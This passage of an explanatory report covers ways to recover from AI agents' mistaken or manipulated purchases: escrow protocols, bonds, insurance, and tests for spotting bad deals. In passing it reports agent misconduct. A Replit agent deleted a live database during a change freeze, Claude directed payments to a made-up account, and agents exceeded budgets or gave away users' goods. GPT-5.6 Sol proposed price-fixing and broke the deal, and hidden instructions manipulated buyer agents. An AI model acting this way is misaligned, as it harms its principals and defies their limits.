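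In the sensor trade, suppose the buyer wants 200 sensors at $48 each, but its agent orders 1,000 and sends $48,000 by bank transfer. The agent used the right credentials and paid the right price for what it ordered, so the bank's checks would find nothing wrong. The buyer has spent $38,400 more than it intended and cannot file a chargeback. It can ask the manufacturer to take back 800 sensors, or claim against the agent's supplier if their contract allows it.

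## Escrow, provisional settlement and bonds

The buyer that sent $48,000 by bank transfer has to ask for its money back, because the manufacturer already has it. Under escrow, a third party or a program would have held the payment until the manufacturer did what it had agreed to. An employee who spotted the error before the sensors shipped could have stopped most of the money from reaching the manufacturer.

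Some designers think payments in most agent deals should stay provisional until somebody has checked the result. They also want money set aside in advance to cover irreversible losses. Escrow is familiar, but most versions for agents are new, and much of the evidence for them comes from simulations.

### Holding the money until the goods ship

Card payments already separate reserving money from collecting it. A hotel can reserve an amount on a guest's card at check-in and collect it at check-out. The Commerce Payments Protocol, which Coinbase and the e-commerce company Shopify launched in 2025, does the same with a smart contract. The buyer's money moves into the contract, and an operator, such as a shop platform or a payment company, directs what happens to it next.

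| Operation | Effect | Who can do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorize | Moves the buyer's money into escrow | Operator, with the buyer's signature |
| Capture | Pays the seller, all at once or in parts | Operator, until the authorisation expires |
| Charge | Authorizes and captures in one step | Operator, with the buyer's signature |
| Void | Returns whatever the seller has not yet received | Operator |
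| Reclaim | Returns the same money without the operator's help | Buyer, after the authorisation expires |
| Refund | Returns money that the seller has already received | Operator, until the refund deadline |

Suppose the $48,000 for the mistaken order is in escrow. If, before the order ships, the manufacturer agrees to reduce it to the 200 sensors the buyer wanted, the operator can capture $9,600 and void the other $38,400. But the buyer can't insist on this. It can reclaim its money only after the authorisation expires, and the contract between the two firms still determines whether it may cancel.

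Escrow could also help with the manufacturer's $4.80 error. The escrow would hold only $4,800, but the operator could void the payment while the sensors were still in the warehouse. If the third firm's $16,000 were in escrow, it could be returned too. The buyer or the third firm might still claim breach of contract, but nobody would have to recover money that another firm had spent. Once the sensors have shipped and the operator has captured the payment, the escrow is empty and can't help the manufacturer.

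The buyer's signature covers the recipient, the maximum amount and the deadlines, so the operator can't change them. Nobody can change the contract's code or switch the contract off, which protects users from a dishonest operator but also means nobody could repair a flaw. Shopify says the contract keeps each operator's payments separate, partly so that operators could move new payments to a corrected version without putting existing ones at risk.

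### Refundable x402 payments

A buyer cannot reverse an "exact" x402 payment. On May 13, 2026, x402's maintainers accepted a specification for a refundable alternative, "authCapture", which uses the Commerce Payments Protocol. The specification came from a developer of x402r, a project that adds escrow, refund periods and arbiters to x402. With authCapture, the seller can either wait while the money is held in escrow or receive it immediately and possibly have to refund it later.

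In the public discussion of A1igator's *Add authCapture scheme specification* (2026), a reviewer asked where a refund would come from if the seller already had the money, and thought it simpler to keep the money in escrow until the buyer's deadline to complain had passed. A1igator agreed that this was better for the buyer, but replied that a seller with few refunds would wait unnecessarily for its money. Such a seller could pay refunds from its own funds or from a bond, and a marketplace could guarantee refunds for sellers with good reputations.

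The reviewer also worried that a buyer's agent would know the operator's address but not how to ask that operator for a refund. An agent that has just found a seller needs machine-readable refund instructions before it pays. One suggestion was to make the operator the same company as the facilitator, the service that already submits x402 payments. A1igator objected that users would then have to trust the facilitator heavily, which x402 is supposed to avoid, and preferred a separate extension that describes how each operator works.

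Coinbase already lets an agent pay through x402 into a "payment session", which the seller can capture, void or refund. In its example, the buyer authorises $100, and the seller captures $60 and then $30, voids the remaining $10, and later refunds $20. If the seller misses the capture deadline, the session blocks further captures but stays open until somebody voids it. The seller's software therefore has to watch for orders it will never complete.

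Agents also use escrow when they hire each other. Every job on the Agent Commerce Protocol, a blockchain system for hiring agents, goes through one shared escrow contract, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026). The contract deducts fees for the platform and an evaluator, then pays the agent that did the job. Sharing one contract is simple, but a flaw in it could affect every payment it holds.

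### Matching the hold on the money to the hold on the goods

A seller's stock system and an escrow contract run on separate clocks. If the warehouse's reservation ends first, the buyer has money tied up for goods it may no longer be able to get. If the escrow expires first, the warehouse might ship goods after the buyer has taken its money back. To prevent this, Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, propose an extra deadline for the seller to commit to delivery, early enough for the payment to go through before the escrow expires.

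Suppose the manufacturer's warehouse reserves 200 sensors until 5:00 p.m. The deadlines might be:

- **4:40 p.m.:** the last moment at which the warehouse can commit to shipping
- **4:50 p.m.:** the escrow expires and the buyer can reclaim its money
- **5:00 p.m.:** the reservation ends

If the warehouse commits at 4:39, the payment should be final before 4:45. Mohammadkhani and colleagues allow a little under five minutes for this, including 60 seconds for the operator to send the capture, 120 seconds for the network to include it, some time for the payment to become final, and 30 seconds for differences between clocks. After 4:40 the warehouse refuses to ship, and the escrow contract rejects any delivery record with a later time. From 4:50 to 5:00 the sensors are still reserved for a buyer that can take its money back, but this is harmless because the warehouse won't release them.

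The argument holds only if the operator acts on time. If its systems fail just after the warehouse commits, the buyer could reclaim $9,600 while the sensors are on their way. Under the design, the operator must then pay the manufacturer.

Somebody also has to report that the delivery happened. For a digital asset, the blockchain may be able to confirm it. For shipped goods, software run by the operator signs a record of what the seller's system reported, and the buyer has perhaps 24 hours to challenge it. If the only evidence is the seller's own statement, the buyer might have 72 hours. If the quality of the work is a matter of opinion, the seller waits until the buyer accepts the work or an arbiter rules.

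A signed shipping record establishes who reported the shipment and when, but as Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that anybody shipped anything. A 24-hour challenge period also seems short for sensors that spend three days in transit, because the buyer can't check the box until the period is over. After that, the buyer mostly depends on the seller's refund rules, which the protocol carries out but doesn't change. If the manufacturer doesn't take back sensors ordered by mistake, the protocol won't force it to.

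The protocol handles simultaneous requests well by reserving part of a seller's limit each time it issues an offer. Suppose the operator allows a seller to have $100,000 of sales still open to refund requests, and the seller has already reached $90,000. If a hundred agents each request a $1,000 quote and the system checks each request separately, it could approve them all and bring the total to $190,000. With $1,000 reserved for each offer, the protocol issues only ten. Firms that run many copies of an agent could use the same method to enforce spending caps.

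The planned operator is XDC AI, the firm where all three authors work. It would decide when to capture each payment, run the software that reports delivery, and control the refund pool. The authors disclose this and say they have not measured a working version. Their timing argument is convincing in theory, but it depends on assumed delays. They plan to test it by deliberately causing failures.

### Deciding when a payment is final

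An escrow contract can carry out a decision about whether a seller kept its side of the deal, but somebody has to make that decision. *TessPay* (2026) proposes a "verify-then-pay" system that releases money after a check. de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, go further and specify when the result of a check should become final. They require all of these conditions:

- The evidence is at least as strong as the parties required in advance.
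- The checkers' combined confidence reaches an agreed level.
- No conflict between the checkers remains unresolved.
- The period for appeals has ended.

Until then, any payment based on the decision is provisional. The payment system has to be able to reverse it, which rules out an "exact" x402 payment.

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan rank an agent's own report of what it did as the weakest evidence. A signed report ranks slightly higher because the signature proves who made it, though not that it is true. Above these are a signed statement from an outside witness and a receipt from a disinterested system, neither of which ranks above the other. Reports from specially secured hardware rank higher still, and mathematical proof ranks highest. A checker's conclusion can rank no higher than the weakest evidence it relied on. If the two firms required an outside receipt, a carrier's record could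 support payment for the sensors, but the selling agent's word could not.

This would prevent some careless payments, but it guarantees only the type of evidence, not that the decision is correct. A carrier's receipt could be genuine even if the box held the wrong sensors. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan say the proof of their guarantee follows immediately from the definitions.

As with the lamps, the mistake may also be in the order rather than the delivery. If the buyer's agent is found to have failed, that is no reason to take money from a manufacturer that delivered. *RAILS* records who was at fault, which could help the buyer claim from the agent's supplier instead. But the supplier has to be able to pay, and a bond is one way to make sure of that.

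### Bonds for damage that repair leaves behind

An agent can also do damage that has little to do with the price of a deal. In one recent case, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database while its user had ordered a freeze on changes. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, designed a system called Recourse for accidents of this kind. They divide an agent's actions into three groups:

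- **Reversible:** actions that software can reliably undo, such as saving a new version of a file.
- **Compensable:** actions that may leave a limited, measurable loss after repair, such as deleting too many database records when a backup exists.
- **Excluded:** actions whose harm nobody can repair or measure credibly in advance, such as leaking private data, making an irreversible transfer or affecting the physical world. These need approval beforehand.

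Before an agent takes a compensable action, its operator has to specify what the agent may touch, how to repair any damage, what evidence will count and how to calculate a payout. The operator, or somebody on its behalf, also locks up a bond. In one sample agreement for a database, the payout is at most $1,000 and the bond is $10,000.

If the agent deletes too many records, software first restores what it can from the backup. The bond then pays only for the records still missing and the time the database was unavailable. Restoring records first keeps the payout small and means the damage can be measured instead of estimated. If the database provider has signed the evidence, the bond pays the claim after a waiting period unless somebody challenges it. Claims with weaker evidence go to an arbiter.

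In simulated database tests, Recourse left 49.8% less uncompensated harm than a system that checked permissions and repaired damage but paid no compensation, with a margin of error of 12.6 percentage points. The table shows results from one set of runs, in artificial units of loss.

| Arrangement | Damage done | Repaired | Paid out | Left uncompensated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 6,796 | 0 | 0 | 6,796 |
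| Permission checks and repair | 6,796 | 1,796 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Human approval | 3,967 | 0 | 0 | 3,967 |
| Central escrow | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |
| Recourse | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |

Payouts account for slightly less than half of the improvement over repair alone. The rest comes from Recourse blocking actions, which avoided 1,332 units of damage. In this test, human approval without any repair also did better than repair alone.

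Central escrow, in which one company holds the money, did exactly as well as Recourse because Bindschaedler and colleagues gave both the same payout rule. The blockchain itself therefore didn't reduce losses in these tests. It would help if the company refused to pay or blocked a complaint, since the smart contract could pay without the company's cooperation.

Recourse also needs somebody to check claims. In a test where claimants exaggerated their losses and nobody challenged them, losses rose about fivefold, from 3,782 units to 18,853. A challenger puts down a deposit, wins the claimant's deposit if the claim is false, and loses its own if the claim is valid. If both deposits are $100 and checking a claim costs $20, a challenge is worthwhile only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be false. If checking costs $100, a challenge is never worthwhile. Small claims could easily go unchecked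 unless somebody pays for the checking.

Simultaneous failures can exhaust the bond. In the tests, a bond of ten times the maximum payout covered up to eight simultaneous failures but not sixteen. That would be a serious weakness for a manufacturer with fifty copies of an agent that all have the same flaw.

The tests covered databases, code repositories and cloud settings, not purchases, and Recourse excludes irreversible payments. Shipping sensors might also count as an effect on the physical world. The 49.8% figure therefore does not measure how much a bond would save on mistaken purchases.

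Repairing first could still apply to purchases if the seller agreed in advance to accept returns. Suppose the manufacturer takes back the 800 extra sensors for a 10% restocking fee. The buyer recovers $34,560, so the bond pays only the $3,840 fee and shipping, instead of the full $38,400.

### Insuring against an agent's errors

With insurance, an outside firm takes on part of the risk for a fee. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose the Agentic Risk Standard, which combines insurance with escrow and collateral. When an agent writes a report, the customer usually risks only the fee, so holding the fee in escrow is enough. But some agents need the customer's money to do the job, and holding back the fee would do little to cover the loss of that money. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, imagines an agent told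 to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars that loses it on an unauthorised bet.

Under the standard, an underwriter can agree to repay the customer in return for a premium. It can also require the agent's provider to put up collateral, which the provider loses if its agent fails in a way the policy covers. In Hua and colleagues' example, a customer exchanges $10, the premium is 20 cents and the collateral is $1. If the agent loses everything, the collateral covers $1 and the underwriter could owe the other $9, which equals 45 premiums. The underwriter therefore loses money if more than about one job in 45 fails this way. If the customer declines the insurance or the provider refuses to put up collateral, a person has to accept the full risk before the money moves.

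Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When premiums equaled expected losses, customers chose insurance for 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent. Adding 10% to the premiums kept it solvent. When premiums doubled, customers chose insurance for only 13% of jobs and their losses fell by only 24%.

These figures make insurance look cheaper than it is, because the simulation doesn't count premiums as a loss to the customer. Much of the reduction in losses is money that customers paid in advance as premiums. Insurance is still worth having for someone who could not afford to lose $10,000 at once. Requiring collateral also prevented some failures, because some providers refused to post it and their jobs never went ahead.

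Customers appeared safest when the underwriter was worst at recognising risky jobs. It then charged very low premiums, and losses fell by as much as 91%. In the most extreme case, it ended more than 67,000 units in debt. A real underwriter would have run out of money well before then, leaving later customers with worthless policies.

Hua and colleagues assumed the failure rates in their simulation, and they consider estimating real ones the main obstacle. They also treated failures as independent, but one faulty update to a popular model could make thousands of agents fail on the same day. An insurer that had priced each job separately might then be unable to pay.

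Once the goods in the sensor sale had shipped, insurance would be the most useful of these arrangements for the manufacturer, because nobody would have to return any sensors. But like a right to undo bad sales, it would give the manufacturer less reason to test its agent. An insurer could respond by requiring a minimum price of $45 or by making the manufacturer cover the first $5,000 of any loss.

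### What the protection costs

Waiting for the money may be fairly cheap for an ordinary seller of physical goods. If the manufacturer borrows at 8% a year, a five-day wait for $48,000 costs it about $53. But a firm that resells constantly, like the buyer in the original sensor sale, would need far more capital to make the same number of trades if it had to wait for each payment.

Bonds can tie up money for longer. At the same interest rate, Recourse's $10,000 database bond costs $800 a year, even if nobody makes a claim. In its tests, a bond equal to one maximum payout worked just as well when failures were independent. An operator can therefore save most of that cost by posting the smaller bond, but it might not cover several failures at once.

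Escrow is poorly suited to small payments. *x402 Open Payments. Open Governance* (2026) reports that x402 handled 75.41 million payments worth $24.24 million in 30 days, or about 32 cents each. Holding and then releasing a payment takes at least two blockchain transactions. Shopify puts the typical transaction fee at less than a cent, so two fees could equal up to 6% of an average payment. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that settling one claim could cost $278 if network fees were high, but a few cents at most at the rate they measured on a test network. For cheap data, bulk refunds would probably work better than escrow.

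Escrow also requires trust in whoever controls the money. Circle dismisses handing the money to an all-powerful arbiter as a trivial solution, and has proposed a stablecoin system that relies less on third parties. But firms that already trade on a marketplace they trust could let it hold their payments, and the Recourse tests give them no reason to expect larger losses if they do. Smart contracts are more useful to agents that meet through an open protocol and share no marketplace.

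The operator's incentives matter even with a smart contract. The Agentic Settlement Protocol charges its fee only when the operator captures a payment. At the 1.5% rate in its example, and before any cap on fees, the operator would earn $720 by releasing the buyer's $48,000 to the manufacturer and nothing by returning it. The operator may have to fund a refund if it releases the money wrongly. This should discourage abuse, but only if the buyer notices the wrongful release and can prove it.

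## Telling a mistaken or manipulated deal from a bad bargain

Before anyone can void an escrow payment, cancel a trade or pay out a bond, somebody has to recognise that the deal went wrong. This can be hard because a mistaken deal often looks like a bad bargain. A bad bargain has worse terms than the principal could have got elsewhere, and the principal normally has to accept it. In a mistaken deal, an error produced terms that the principal never wanted. In a manipulated deal, the other side got its terms by deceiving the agent or improperly pressuring it. In all three cases, a high price can be the only visible sign of a problem.

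Nobody appears to publish figures on how often real agents make mistaken deals, and some early deals left little evidence to check. *Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an unaudited estimate that agents on one blockchain platform did more than $3 million of business with each other without escrow or any verification. Most figures come from experiments, many of them with models that developers have since replaced.

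### How often agents broke their limits

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and homes. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller had an estimate of the wholesale cost. Each buyer had one of five budgets. For a product with a retail price of $48 and a wholesale cost of $30, the budgets would be $57.60, $48, $39, $30 and $24. The $24 budget was below the wholesale cost, so no price could satisfy both sides and the agents should have walked away.

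| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

These averages understate the rate when budgets were tight, because they include budgets at or above the retail price, which no buyer exceeded. At the lowest budget, the worst seller accepted a price below cost almost 18.5% of the time. GPT-4o-mini had the best figure among buyers, but it closed relatively few deals, which may have given it fewer chances to overspend.

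A generous budget caused a different problem. Some buyers paid more than the retail price, often after they had told the seller their budget, although Zhu and colleagues had instructed them not to reveal it unless necessary. The DeepSeek models and the newer GPT models avoided this. But buyers in general bargained less when they had more to spend, and the average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest.

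Weaker models also got worse prices. Compared with deals in which DeepSeek-R1 was both buyer and seller, weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more and weaker sellers earned 7% to 14% less. Paying 2% more on a $48,000 order, an extra $960, is a bad bargain, but it would be hard to call it a mistake, because the agent stayed within its instructions and negotiated less well than the other side.

All nine models are now old, and no one seems to have published the same budget test on current models. The over-budget purchases are also the easiest of these errors to recognise, and a hard block on spending would have stopped all of them.

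### Taking the first offer

An agent can stay within its budget and still choose badly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents search for a business, exchange messages with its agent, receive proposals and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. The businesses were either Mexican restaurants or contractors.

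In the experiment, a customer benefits only if the purchase includes everything they asked for. Suppose a customer wants a meal at a restaurant with parking, and such meals cost $20 on average. A suitable meal is worth twice the average price to the customer, or $40. If the agent buys one for $18, the customer gains $22, but if it pays $18 at a restaurant without parking, the customer loses the $18.

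GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the marketplace gave each agent the three best matches, but did less well when they had to search for themselves. Longer lists of search results also reduced the total benefit to customers. With 100 results instead of three, it fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

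The agents also favoured whichever proposal arrived first. They chose it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and hardly ever chose the third. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time. A fast seller can therefore beat a cheaper one, and the customer's agent may never see the cheaper offer. Taking the first proposal does no harm if the later ones are no better, and busy people do it too.

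Experiments from 2026 suggest that the habit has lasted. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) found a similar problem in sellers, with leading models fixating on the current bid instead of looking for other buyers. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues gave agents information about what the other side valued. The agents described those preferences accurately but did not reliably get better terms as a result. The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on what each side valued.

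Even so, most deals between agents may go well. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, agents reached agreement in 98% to 99% of negotiations and achieved about 95% of the possible joint gain. They took about three rounds, compared with one or two for ideal bargainers, and losses from delay reduced the gain to about 66% of the maximum. But joint gain is the sum of both sides' gains, so it can be high even when one side does badly.

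### How often manipulation worked

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses use false claims or hidden instructions to win customers. The effect depended almost entirely on the customer's model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically sent the manipulating business fewer than one of three possible payments, although Gemini's average reached 1.6 in one restaurant test. GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent it all three.

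The experiment included honest businesses for comparison, and a court could use the same method. The test from the Renault case is whether the machine would have acted differently with the correct information. This is hard to judge from one run of a language model but easier from many. If a buyer's agent accepts an offer in 9 runs out of 100 without the false statement and in 80 with it, the statement very probably caused the deal. This works only if the same version of the model is still available and somebody has kept the messages.

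Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School has run more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, some over jobs and leases, according to 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese report based on Financial Times coverage. Some strategies weakened the other agent's ability to represent its user, and in one case an agent tried to make its opponent disclose private information. The report also says Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is considering how suspicious a negotiating agent should be. An agent will lose money if it trusts too easily and turn down good offers if it suspects everybody.

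### Real losses in small shops

Anthropic's *Project Vend* also let Claude trade with real money, putting Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small office shop for about a month in 2025. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and customers talked it into discounts and free goods. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also passed up $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. Remedies for mistaken deals can't fix that last mistake, because no deal was made.

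Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) found that weeks with a loss mostly disappeared with newer models and better tools. One of the most useful changes was to make the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price.

Adding a second agent as a manager helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the manager approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks this was partly because both agents ran on the same model and so had the same blind spots. A firm that uses a copy of its own agent to look for mistaken deals could have the same problem.

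The newsroom shop that gave away its stock, a later test in the same project, ended more than $1,000 in the red, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) lists the case as an AI incident. People trying to break the system caused the loss, so it is a poor guide to ordinary trade.

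Andon Labs, which ran these shops with Anthropic, now has larger ones. In its Stockholm café, an agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). Nobody had manipulated the agent, and nothing suggests that the prices were unusual or that the supplier had any reason to know the kitchen had no stove.

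A deal can also be wrong when both sides want it. In the office shop, an employee proposed a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for January at 65 cents a pound. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. The rivals had relied on its promise, but few people would want a marketplace to enforce an agreement to fix prices.

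### Bad bargains that nobody noticed

People may not be able to tell how well their agent did. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. Each employee had $100 to spend, and nobody could intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods afterwards.

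Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods, though only one version counted. In two versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the larger Claude Opus 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so these are large differences. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

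The employees rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant perfectly fair. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. The employees were volunteers trading with colleagues for small sums, and a firm that buys sensors every week would know prices better. Still, a remedy that depends on the loser complaining will probably miss many cases like these.

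One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had correctly worked out what he liked, but nobody had told it what he owned. A more controlled experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), suggests that missing information like this matters more than poor bargaining. Employees in six offices each talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and agents then traded books for them. Each person also ranked ten books. The agents put pairs of books in the same order as their users 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The agents traded well, and Anthropic attributes most of the shortfall to missing information about the users.

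Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books their users liked less so that every agent could get one. This was kind to the other participants, but a user who hadn't asked for generosity could fairly say that the agent had given away something that wasn't its own.

### Four tests on three deals

Four tests could identify a deal that should not stand: its distance from a reference price, a breach of the mandate, what the other side knew, and what was reasonable to expect. They can give different answers to the same deal, as these three examples show:

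- **The sensor slip:** an employee types $4.80 instead of $48, and a buyer's agent orders 1,000 sensors.
- **The custom service:** a software firm's agent offers to connect sensors to twelve old machines for $6,000. It has misread the request as covering one machine, and the full job will cost the firm $30,000.
- **The persistent seller:** a selling agent wears down a buyer's agent, without any false statement, until it pays $55 each for 150 sensors available elsewhere at $48. The total is $8,250, and the buyer's spending cap is $10,000.

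The first two are mistakes by the seller, and the third is a poor deal for the buyer. The table shows whether each test, used alone, would identify the problem.

| Test | Sensor slip | Custom service | Persistent seller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from a reference price | Yes | No price to compare | Only with a threshold below about 15% |
| Breach of the mandate | Only if the seller set a minimum price | Only if the mandate covers the scope of the job | No |
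| What the other side knew | Depends on whose knowledge counts | Only if the buyer had reason to suspect an error | No |
| What was reasonable to expect | Probably | Arguable | Probably not |

#### Distance from a reference price

The price test works best on the mistaken sensor offer, which is 90% too low. It would give a false alarm if the manufacturer were deliberately clearing out old stock at $4.80.

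False alarms could be common wherever agents haggle. The same bike sold for $65 in one deal and $38 in another, 42% less, and neither sale involved an obvious error. If a marketplace took $65 as the reference price and applied NYSE's 6% threshold for early trading, it would cancel the $38 sale. A threshold wide enough to allow that sale would also miss the persistent seller, whose price is less than 15% too high.

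Personalised prices make the comparison even harder, because what one customer paid is weak evidence of what the next should pay. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field study in which personalised prices raised a firm's expected profit by 19% over the best single price, though more than 60% of customers paid less.

For the custom service, Xie's theoretical model shows why even two fair-minded agents may not agree on a reference price. Suppose the job costs the seller $30,000 and both agents want to split the gain equally. If the seller's agent estimates that the work is worth $50,000 to the buyer, it will consider $40,000 fair. If the buyer's agent estimates $36,000, it will consider $33,000 fair. If the service sold for $37,000, the seller's agent would think the buyer got a bargain, while the buyer's agent would think the buyer overpaid. To judge the price, a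 marketplace would need a third estimate, which might be no better than the first two.

#### Breach of the mandate

The mandate test needs no market price, so it can work for a custom job. If the software firm had told its agent to charge at least $2,000 per machine, an offer of $6,000 for twelve would break the rule. But the agent thought it was pricing one machine, so the offer would have passed the agent's own check. Somebody would have to compare the mandate with the written request, not with the agent's understanding of it.

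The test misses every mistake that the mandate doesn't mention. The café's agent was allowed to order eggs, the snowboard was something its owner would like, and the persistent seller's price was within the buyer's cap. The book experiment suggests how much a short conversation can leave out. A lower price limit would have caught the $55 sensors, but it would also have kept the buyer from paying extra in an emergency.

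False alarms occur when an agent's limits are more exact than its principal's wishes. Suppose a principal asks for exactly 200 sensors, but the seller packs them in boxes of 30. If the agent orders seven boxes, it gets 210 sensors and breaches its mandate, but the principal would probably be content.

#### What the other side knew

This test is fairer to the other side because the deal stands unless they had reason to see the problem. In the sensor slip, the answer depends on whether a court considers the programmer's beliefs or what a reasonable buyer would have noticed. In the custom service, if the buyer had also received quotes of $35,000 and $41,000, it would have good reason to suspect the $6,000 one. A buyer with no other quotes might reasonably think the job was easy, and a software firm might bid low on purpose to win a new customer.

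With the persistent seller, the test fails for a more basic reason, which is that knowing a customer is getting a poor deal is different from knowing the customer has made an error. The selling agent may know that $48 sensors are available elsewhere, but many ordinary salespeople also know that their customers could pay less elsewhere. If courts treated that knowledge as knowledge of an error, almost any profitable sale could be undone.

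The agents' own notes won't always settle the matter. Cosentino and colleagues found that agents identified the other side's preferences early in their written reasoning. A note that the buyer badly needs sensors by Friday reflects ordinary bargaining, but a note that the price is probably a typing error shows that the agent suspected a mistake. Reid and colleagues warn that language models frequently misstate how confident they are, so even the second kind of note should be read with care. If an agent wrote "possible error" beside every cheap offer, its owner would appear to have knowingly exploited a mistake in each one it accepted.

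#### What was reasonable to expect

Few people would expect a manufacturer to sell at a tenth of its list price, so this test probably catches the mistake in the sensor deal. The custom service is a harder case because estimates for unusual work vary widely, and the firms might need an expert to explain whether $6,000 was merely cheap or obviously impossible.

A firm that knows its model makes errors may struggle to claim that a particular error was unexpected, and measured error rates make this harder. If a model goes over budget in 2% of negotiations, a firm that uses it for 10,000 negotiations should expect about 200 breaches. Whether an error is unexpected also depends on the model. After the Microsoft experiment, a firm using GPT-4o had good reason to expect that sellers could manipulate the model, while a firm using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had much less reason to. The other side often won't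 know which model it is dealing with.

Unexpected deals can be good. An agent asked for 200 sensors might buy 1,000 at $30 each because its principal uses 200 every month. Undoing that order would cost the buyer money.

### When most alarms are false

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common mistakes are. Suppose a marketplace handles 10,000 deals, of which 1% are mistaken, and its test catches 90% of the mistaken deals but wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. The test would flag 90 mistaken deals and 495 sound ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be correct. If 10% of the deals were mistaken, about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. As agents make fewer mistakes, a growing share of alarms will be false unless the tests improve too.

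This is a good reason to use the price and mandate tests to pick out deals for review, and to cancel automatically only in extreme cases, such as a 90% price gap on a standard sensor. A 15% gap is a reason to read the messages, which might show that urgent delivery or a longer warranty explains it.

The custom service has no such easy test. Reid and colleagues say that agents struggle most in work whose results nobody can check immediately, so agents may well make the most mistakes in the deals where mistakes are hardest to recognise. The best protection is probably for the buyer's agent to restate the job before accepting, as "twelve machines for $6,000 in total". The software firm's agent could then notice its misreading, and if it confirmed the price anyway, the buyer would have a better reason to rely on that price.

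The buyer in the last example lost $1,050. Unless it can point to a false statement, it has little to distinguish its case from that of any other firm that paid too much, and an investigation could cost more than it recovers. It would do better to require its agent to get a second quote.

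## The cost of cancellation to others and the risk of abuse

Undoing a mistaken deal takes money or goods back from somebody. Few people will object if that person knew about the mistake, but the loss can also fall on a trader who did nothing wrong, or on a later buyer who didn't know about it. Being able to cancel also gives people a reason to call a deal a mistake when it has only turned out badly.

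On March 8, 2022, the London Metal Exchange (LME) cancelled about $12 billion of nickel trades, more than any exchange had cancelled before. Its staff had already established that the trades were intentional, so the case shows the harm cancellation does when there is no mistake to correct.

### The nickel trades of March 8, 2022

The trades were mostly futures, agreements to buy or sell nickel at a fixed price for later delivery, usually in three months. A firm that has sold nickel it doesn't yet own is "short", and it loses money as the price rises. *Central Clearing and Trade Cancellation* (Heilbron, 2024) reports that Tsingshan, a Chinese metals producer, was short by between 100,000 and 300,000 tonnes, at $18,000 to $19,000 a tonne. It had arranged about 80% of this directly with banks, where the LME couldn't see it. A nickel producer may be unable to settle such a position with its own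 metal, because the LME accepts only certain kinds of refined nickel. Stocks of that nickel in LME warehouses had fallen from 173,000 tonnes to about 80,000 in five months, according to *Negative Oil & Nickel Squeeze* (2026).

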